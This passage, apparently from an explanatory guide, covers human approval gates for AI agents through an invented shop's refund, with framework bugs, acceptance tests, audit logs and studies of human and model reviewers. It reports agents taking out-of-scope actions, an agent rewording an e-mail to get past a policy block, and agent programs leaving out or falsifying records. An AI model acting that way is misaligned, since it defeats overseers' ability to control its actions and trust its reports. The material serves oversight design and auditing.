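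In five of the seven unfinished cases, the model asked for confirmation again. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, cancelled one order and then asked about a second cancellation that already had approval. One of the five requests was probably justified, because the model had found a price difference to disclose. In the other two, GPT-6.1 Sol confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange during a longer conversation.

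Restating exactly what the approval covered seemed to help GPT-6.1 Sol, which completed all 150 matched runs, up from 142. But Claude Haiku 5.5 became fully reliable on two tasks and lost full reliability on three, so the wording doesn't fix the problem in general. The shop can avoid the problem for the refund itself by having the gate execute the stored action after approval, so that the model doesn't have to keep track of the approval or request the refund again.

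### How frameworks lose or misuse an approval

Deng and colleagues tested the frameworks with the proposed actions and decisions held fixed, so the model couldn't have caused a missing effect. They found a different failure in each of three frameworks.

CrewAI 1.15.37 failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved effects after a pause. It had saved each approval correctly, but when the pause came where parallel branches join or where the flow chooses its next branch, it didn't put the approved step back on its list of work. The supervisor's screen could therefore show a refund as approved when it would never be sent. After Deng and colleagues fixed this in a copy of the code, all 672 approved effects happened. CrewAI had stopped all 672 refused effects even before the fix, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the fault.

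Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require a yes or no before a tool runs. Deng and colleagues gave version 2.14.0 three tasks, each with two cancellations to approve. When both approvals arrived in one combined reply, only one cancellation ran, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the approvals arrived in separate replies, both ran. The fault therefore lies in how ADK handles the combined reply, and a developer using that version can avoid it by sending each approval separately.

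Agno 3.1.12, another framework, made a bank transfer that no longer met the condition of its approval. The approver had allowed the transfer only if a certain reserve stayed in the account, but another authorised payment then reduced the balance. Agno resumed the confirmed call without checking the condition again, and made the transfer in all four runs of this scenario with each model.

Agno also mishandled withdrawals. In some runs, the approver withdrew one transfer and approved another in the message that resumed the work, but Agno executed the old transfer before processing the message. At the shop, a withdrawal typed into the agent's chat could arrive too late in the same way, so the supervisor should withdraw approval directly in the gate's record of the refund.

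### Workflows that ignore a refusal

Deng and colleagues chose 100 workflows from an archive of 5,606 that people had published for n8n, the office-automation tool. They replaced the outside services with stand-ins and ran each approval path twice, once approving the action and once refusing it. They excluded workflows that didn't finish, that did nothing even after approval, or whose two runs weren't comparable. Refusal stopped the action in 55 of the remaining 59 workflows. In the other 4, the action went ahead anyway.

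Three of the four never checked which button the person pressed, so even after a refusal, one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth had a separate branch for refusals, but that branch set the status field to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

None of these rates estimates how common the faults are in use, because Deng and colleagues looked for cases likely to go wrong and repeated many of them in different combinations. The 672 CrewAI runs, for instance, come from only 42 original proposals, and the omission rate of exactly half probably reflects which kinds of pause they tested. They also picked n8n workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. The results do show that each fault exists and that a paired test can find it.

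The same records help to locate a fault. A builder compares the decision, the model's request, the framework's dispatch of the tool and the final effect, in that order, and looks for the first mismatch:

- If the supervisor approved the refund but the model never requested it, the problem is probably in what the model knew about unfinished work.
- If the model requested it but the framework never sent it, the problem is in the framework's scheduling.
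- If the money left after a refusal, the problem is usually in the branch that should have read her answer.

### What a workflow graph can show

A builder can find some faults without running the workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that converts a workflow from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or ADK into a graph of steps and arrows. To check for a missing approval, the program removes every human step from the graph and looks for a path from the start to a sensitive tool. If it finds one, it prints that path.

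Suppose a developer at the invented shop adds a shortcut for loyal customers:

```
start -> read complaint -> supervisor approves -> refund
start -> read complaint -> loyal customer -> refund
```

The refund is still reachable through the loyal-customer branch when the supervisor's step is removed. A test with real complaints would miss this unless one of them came from a loyal customer.

Agentproof also finds steps with no way forward and loops with no way out, either of which could leave an approved refund unfinished. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. Of 18 sample workflows, it found that 5 had structural defects and 10 had no human step. Xavier and colleagues wrote those workflows and put faults in some of them, so the results are evidence of what the program can detect but weak evidence about real workflows.

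In LangGraph, the program recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would mistake a step called "supervisor_decision" for a model call and raise a false alarm. More seriously, it would presumably accept "human_readable_summary" as an approval step and miss a real gap. It also assumes that a run can follow every arrow, so it may report paths that the workflow's own conditions rule out.

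Agentproof can't detect a workflow that ignores the approver's answer, because its graph shows which arrows are conditional but omits the conditions. The four faulty n8n workflows all had an approval step in the right place, so they passed Deng and colleagues' check for a gate and failed only when they ran. A static check could catch such faults if it also examined the conditions, and Deng and colleagues' toolkit checks for n8n workflows that never test the approval answer.

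Agentproof's rules about the order of events also need care. The sample "Deploy approval" rule requires an approval after one deployment and before the next, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves doesn't break it. For a refund, the builder should use the check that removes human steps, because that check requires the approval to come first.

A graph also doesn't show the order's version, a crash or a second click. The shop can run the graph check after every change to the workflow, since it takes almost no effort, and test the rest by running the gate.

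### An acceptance test for the refund gate

The cases below test whether the invented shop's gate follows the rules from the earlier sections. Each starts from the same saved copy, with a $500 refund pending on order 1042 at version 7. A stand-in for the payment service keeps its own log. Approvals expire after 15 minutes.

| Case | What the test does | Gate's log | Payment log |
|---|---|---|---|
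| Approval | Approves and changes nothing else | Approved, executing, done | One $500 refund |
| Refusal | Refuses and changes nothing else | Refused | Empty |
| Altered amount | Changes the request to $550 after the approval | Approved, then blocked: digests differ | Empty |
| Changed order | Refunds $200 by telephone after the approval | Approved, then blocked: order at version 8 | The $200 refund only |
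| Expired approval | Stops the payment program for 16 minutes after the approval | Approved, then expired | Empty |
| Late answer | Approves two minutes after the request's deadline | Expired, with the late answer saved | Empty |
| Repeated approval | Delivers the same click twice | One approval; the second click changes nothing | One $500 refund |
| Two workers | Starts two copies of the payment program on one approval | One move to executing; the other copy changes nothing | One $500 refund |
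| Withdrawn approval | Withdraws the approval before the payment starts | Approved, then withdrawn | Empty |
| Revoked approver | Ends the supervisor's right to approve refunds after she approves | Approved, then blocked: approver no longer authorised | Empty |
| Crash while pending | Kills the gate, restarts it, then approves | Pending before and after the restart, then approved, executing, done | One $500 refund |
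| Lost confirmation | Pays but drops the reply, then has the agent propose the refund again | Outcome unknown, new proposal held, then done after a look-up | One $500 refund |
| Combined reply | Approves refunds on orders 1042 and 1057 in one reply | Both approved, executing, done | One refund on each order |

Most rows differ from the plain approval in one respect, so the plain approval is their control. The crash and combined-reply rows also need runs with a refusal. A refused refund should stay refused after the crash. The combined reply should approve one refund and refuse the other, to check that the gate applies each answer to the correct refund.

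The changed-order test should fail unless the payment log is empty and the gate's log contains the expected reason. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, point out that a missing effect doesn't show which control prevented it. If the test takes 20 minutes, the approval expires, and even a gate that never checks the version blocks the refund.

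Xia and colleagues also found that ordinary maintenance can stop a check from running without any change to the code. In DeepSeek Harness, a program for running agents, they installed one plugin that checked edits against a policy and another that asked an operator for approval. Switching the policy plugin from observing to enforcing moved it behind the approval plugin. The operator then approved a prohibited edit, which went through without a policy check even though both plugins were still active. In another program, OpenCode, saving an "always allow" rule had a similar effect, because the policy plugin reviewed only requests that still needed a person's approval. The shop should rerun the whole table after it changes a setting, reloads a plugin or saves a standing permission.

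Builders could easily leave out a test with two workers, since the gate may work perfectly when answers arrive one at a time. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) had several processes resume the same saved approval at once. In 36 of 40 configurations, the action ran once for every process, so ten processes would have paid ten refunds. With two processes on separate machines, the action ran twice in all ten repetitions.

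The crash test has to kill the process outright. Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat recorded work after an ordinary pause but did after the operating system killed the process. A test that only simulates an error inside the process could miss this.

### Records for reconstructing one decision

Months later, an auditor may ask who approved the refund on order 1042, what she saw, and whether exactly that refund went out. To answer, the auditor needs these records, all with the refund's identifier:

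| Record | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The full action, its digest, who asked for it, the run, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools | Gate |
| Screen | The facts and wording the supervisor saw, the order's version, and when the page loaded | Gate |
| Decision | Her answer, any edit, the time, the expiry time and the version of the refund rules | Gate |
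| Authority | How she logged in, and the rule or loan that let her approve $500 at that moment | Login and staff systems |
| Checks and attempts | The result of every check before payment, each change of state, and any retries, late answers or withdrawals | Gate |
| Payment | Amount, account, time, credential and idempotency key | Payment company |

Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the version of the software that displayed the evidence, so that an auditor can reproduce the page. Without that version, the shop could prove that the gate had stored a warning about earlier refunds, but not that the supervisor's page displayed it.

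The log should also include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's first e-mail. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final e-mail, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the rule.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Such a log may help explain why the agent proposed $500, but it can't show that anyone approved the payment.

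It also matters who writes each record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the program running the agent wrote the record. They then made one of these programs falsify its record in 28 runs, half by leaving out a reply from the model and half by inventing a sentence. The program protected the record with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it shows only that nobody has changed the record since the program wrote it.

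A second log outside the program worked much better. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs and detected 64 of 66 altered records, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. They also found that SWE-agent, an unmodified research tool, had omitted tool calls made by the model from its record in 19 of 28 runs. For the shop, the payment company's records can serve as the second log.

The auditor should look up each payment in the approval log to find refunds that nobody approved, and look up each approval in the payment log to find approved refunds that were never paid.

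*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that the auditor must define the exact claim before opening any log. An auditor can test whether every refund paid with the agent's credential in November had a valid approval for the same digest under version 3 of the refund rules, but "a person approves every refund" is too vague to test. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but the paper notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle such a claim.

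One payment without an approval disproves the claim if the approval log is complete for that period. A note in the agent's own log that the supervisor confirmed the refund doesn't count as an approval, because the agent's side wrote it. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every payment in November to an approval. If a disk failure destroys an hour of approval records, the auditor can't conclude that nobody approved the refunds paid in that hour. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the verdict on those refunds is "undecidable", and the auditor reports which log is missing and treats its loss as a separate failure.

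## Checking that reviewers really review

A gate can pass the whole acceptance test and still let bad refunds through, because the supervisor may press Approve without noticing the problem. Long runs of requests wear down attention (*approval fatigue*), and people tend to accept a machine's proposal even when they can see evidence against it (*automation bias*). The gate's log doesn't reveal either one, since it records careless and careful approvals the same way.

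### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers have studied this problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents in which the automation needed their consent to act. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, air traffic control gave a wrong instruction, and in others the automation carried out a sound instruction badly. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define carrying out an instruction badly as doing less than the pilot expects, doing more, or doing the task in an undesirable way.

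The pilots often missed the conflict and so didn't stop the action, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) that pilots look at the instruments that would confirm what they expect, so they have no reason to look where an unexpected change would appear. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

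The supervisor could make the same mistake with order 1042. She expects a $500 refund, so she checks the amount and the order number. If the action also cancels the customer's warranty, she may miss the cancellation even though her screen lists it. The gate should put anything beyond the usual refund first, or require a separate approval for it.

Telling reviewers to trust the agent less may not help. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection, as did high trust in air traffic control. People also want less control when they are busy. The 206 airline pilots surveyed for *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred to give consent before the automation acted, but under high workload or time pressure their preference shifted towards letting it act by itself.

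### A pause that one key cleared

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. *The Operator Interface*, which accompanies their account, describes two ways the machine could stop after detecting an error. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset, but after a "treatment pause" the operator only had to press P for "proceed".

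Operators could see up to 40 such pauses in a day, with messages as cryptic as "malfunction 54". With this design, they got used to the pauses and came to believe that the errors didn't endanger patients, but a serious fault produced the same kind of pause. More attentive operators might not have prevented the overdoses, since the fault lay in the machine and the message didn't explain the danger. A shop does something similar if a $10 voucher and a suspicious $500 refund produce the same box and button.

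### What an approval rate can't show

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask them to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93% for permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic takes the second figure as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but the rate can't show it, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad:

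| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Good requests refused | 0 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A reviewer with a high approval rate can still be good at catching actions it should refuse. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test.

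Anthropic's better evidence of reflexive clicking is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, a plan gives the user more to disagree with, and a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

The approval rate also leaves out people who bypass prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

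A long run of approvals is therefore a poor reason to create a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. If the shop's gate offered "always allow" after 50 approvals in a row, it might create a standing permission from approvals the supervisor gave because they were tired.

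### How often people catch a bad request

Measuring how often reviewers catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

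This is direct evidence that people miss dangerous requests, though the exact rate may not carry over to a shop. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, while a supervisor may have to answer for the $500. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline was measured across different people at different points, not by following one person through a session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automated review the default.

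Reviewers can also miss defects despite making an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked an agent's programming work by running tests and inspecting outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although how often they detected defects varied widely. The shop therefore can't judge its reviewers by how long they spend on a page or how sure they feel.

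### Thirty hours of review a day

Suppose the invented shop grows until its agents send 1,200 requests a day, and a proper review takes 90 seconds:

$$1{,}200 \times 90\ \text{seconds} = 108{,}000\ \text{seconds} = 30\ \text{hours}.$$

If one person can review attentively for five hours a day, the shop needs six reviewers. If it has only two, they have 30 seconds for each request, so the shop's staffing prevents them from reviewing properly.

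The possible savings depend on what the requests are. Say 300 are refunds of $500, 900 are vouchers of $10, and 1% of each are wrong. That makes three bad refunds and nine bad vouchers, worth $1,590 in all. Assume that a reviewer catches 80% of the bad requests, or 60% when approving in batches:

| Arrangement | Review time a day | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 30 hours | $318 |
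| Review only the refunds | 7.5 hours | $390 |
| Review everything in batches of ten, at four minutes a batch | 8 hours | $636 |
| Review a random fifth and release the rest | 6 hours | $1,336 |
| Review all refunds and a random tenth of the vouchers | 9.75 hours | $383 |

Dropping vouchers from review saves 22.5 hours and adds only $72 in losses. Reviewing a sample also saves time, but it lets most bad refunds through, so it suits only actions the shop could afford to release without review. Sampling vouchers prevents hardly any loss, but it would reveal a rise in the share of bad ones from 1% to 10%.

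Batching works best for requests that are alike, such as 300 refunds for the same double charge. The screen still has to list every refund and let the supervisor remove any of them, and the gate should record a separate approval for each.

The table is calculated as if reviewers catch the same share of bad actions however much work they have. If reviewing everything lowers that share to 50%, the first row's loss rises to $795, about twice the loss from reviewing only the refunds. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfect for a fixed number of requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When that fixed number was 50, sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 72% of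 actions let through 22%.

No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence that detection does fall, but nobody has yet used such data to find the best number of requests for a real reviewer, so an organization would have to measure this for its own reviewers.

### Planting bad requests

The shop can measure its reviewers by slipping known bad requests into the queue:

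1. Write requests that break a definite rule, such as a second full refund on an order that the shop has already refunded. Turan had three model "personas" label the same 125 actions and found only moderate agreement about which were risky, so a request that merely looks doubtful makes a poor test.
2. Attach each to an invented order and customer, so that no real person gets a message about it.
3. Put its identifier on a list that makes the payment service refuse it even with a valid approval. Before the first trial, approve one on purpose and check that the payment log stays empty.
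4. Place it in the ordinary queue at a random time, where it looks like any other request.
5. Record the decision, the time it took and how many requests the reviewer had already handled.
6. Tell the reviewer afterwards, and mark the request as a test in the permanent log.

The block in the third step has to be in the payment service, because the trial must leave the approver free to say yes. Anthropic made its test safe by changing only the text shown to the testers, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

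Reviewers need feedback because they may otherwise never learn what they missed. Leveson and Turner describe a woman in Yakima, Washington, whose skin reddened in a striped pattern after treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in December 1985. Her treatment on the machine continued, and nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after investigators understood later accidents.

Staff should know that the shop plants test requests, but not when. If the shop punishes staff for approving bad ones, they can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, so the shop also needs to plant requests that look odd but follow the rules.

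Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted requests. The true rate could differ from 80% by chance. With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 71\%\ \text{to}\ 87\%.$$

Catching 320 of 400 would narrow this to between 76% and 84%. At one planted request for every 100 real refunds, the shop plants three a day and needs 34 days to reach 100. Each of five reviewers would then have seen only 20, and the interval for a reviewer who catches 16 of those runs from 58% to 92%. The shop can use these numbers to judge its review process, but they are too rough for ranking individual reviewers.

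Planting more mistakes would speed up the test but could make reviewers unusually alert. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. When a real bad refund turns up, the shop should add one like it to the planted set.

### Changing the screen

The best evidence from tests with people is for clearer display. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, the agent asked to send the file `report.csv` to an auditor. The request looked harmless, but the user had allowed the agent to send the auditor only summary totals, and the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows.

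Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

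Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contain the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them of 7.9 percentage points could be chance (the interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Half of all requests were unsafe, far more than a shop would normally see, so these rates may be too optimistic for routine work.

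More detail doesn't always help reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of an agent's steps. A new display helped people find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also raised users' false confidence. For the refund, the top of the screen could read: "This pays $500 to the card used for order 1042. The shop has already refunded $200. After this, the total will be $700 on a $500 order." Each sentence can link to the records behind it.

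### Delays, rotation and fewer prompts

A forced delay, such as a button that stays grey for five seconds, has much weaker support. Olson and Sarter's pilots did worse under time pressure, which is a reason to give reviewers enough time, but a forced wait doesn't ensure that they read the request. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the group with the chronological log took longest and still approved more unsafe requests than the group with the consequence statement. Five seconds on each of 1,200 requests would also add 100 minutes of waiting a day. Extra steps also tend to get removed. When Therac-25 operators complained about how long it took to enter a treatment plan, the manufacturer let them copy data with the return key, a change that *The Operator Interface* connects to several accidents. If the shop wants a delay, it should use it only for the few refunds where a mistake would do the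 most harm.

Rotating reviewers could plausibly help, but this is largely untested. The low catch rate after 50 prompts suggests changing reviewers before they reach that number, which takes about 75 minutes at 90 seconds a request. Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention. The shop can find out by comparing the catch rates for planted requests just before and just after each change.

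Fewer prompts save time but don't automatically improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another saw only ten actions a model had picked out, including all seven that overreached, and blocked 53.9% of those seven. The third group set rules in advance for kinds of action, averaged 10.9 prompts and blocked about 40%.

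People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as people in the other groups. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted, since nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that people use the time saved to review the remaining requests more carefully.

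Asking reviewers to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes this approach in Devin, a coding agent that presents its plan for approval and later its finished change. The supervisor could approve "collect the parcel, then refund $500" as one plan, but the gate must still check each exact action against the plan.

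The shop can also measure which reviews are worth keeping. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, tossed a coin at each tool call of a simulated retail agent to decide whether a stronger model would review it, then compared how often the tasks succeeded. For an agent using GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes helped, while the effect for payment changes was uncertain. For one using Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference overall but helped with account details. The reviewer was a model, so the results don't transfer to people, but the shop could run the same experiment with its staff on low-value vouchers. It shouldn't do this with $500 refunds, because some would be released without review.

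### A model as the reviewer

A second model can review requests without getting tired. In Codex, the agent works freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval for anything outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way, so people had to answer only three requests instead of 720.

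Published error rates vary enormously:

| Reviewer and test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by staff (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, the command shown to testers (Anthropic) | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions and real requests (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

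The 17% is based on about nine misses, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from testing Claude Code's reviewer on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear. The reviewer missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer never examines. Among the 160 it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't.

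These figures are compatible because Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, while Anthropic's 0.4% comes from everyday work. They also tested the April version, which Anthropic has since strengthened. But an agent that handles complaints will meet plenty of unclear instructions. According to Anthropic, in the cases its reviewer missed, it usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words had authorised the action. An instruction such as "Sort this customer out" could lead to the same mistake at the shop.

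The best argument for automated review is that people review badly in practice. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 937 of the planted commands, while the human testers caught 143. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

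Anthropic recommends that people review important changes to live systems, and acknowledges that its automated reviewer may be worse than a person carefully checking every action. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their own reviewer and don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

A reviewing model also needs the right information. Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision. Detailed explanations can also lead a reviewer to reject good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgments from five models that audited other models' work. The auditors could always see the contrary evidence and found nearly all errors, but longer accounts of the work made some of them reject more correct answers. The shop should test a model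 with planted good requests as well as bad ones, just as it tests people.

### Combining the two

How the shop combines a model with a person matters more than it may seem. Let the model catch a share $m$ of bad requests and the person a share $h$, and suppose their mistakes are independent. If either can refuse a request, together they catch

$$1 - (1-m)(1-h).$$

If the model releases what it considers safe and the person decides only on what it flags, together they catch only $mh$ of bad refunds, because one gets through if either the model misses it or the person approves it. With $m$ = 90% and $h$ = 80%, this arrangement catches 72%, while the first catches 98%. Yan's second group used this arrangement. The model flagged every out-of-bounds action, but people still approved 46% of them.

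As with two human approvers, the model's mistakes and the supervisor's probably aren't independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, so adding their refusals to the model's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Some of the shop's planted requests should carry a false all-clear from the model, to test whether the supervisor simply follows it.

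For vouchers, the shop could let the model decide alone and check a random sample of its decisions. For refunds like the one on order 1042, the model can refuse a request or flag a problem, but only the supervisor can approve. She still has to read as many good refunds as before, so the 7.5 hours of review remain, and the shop needs enough people to do them.
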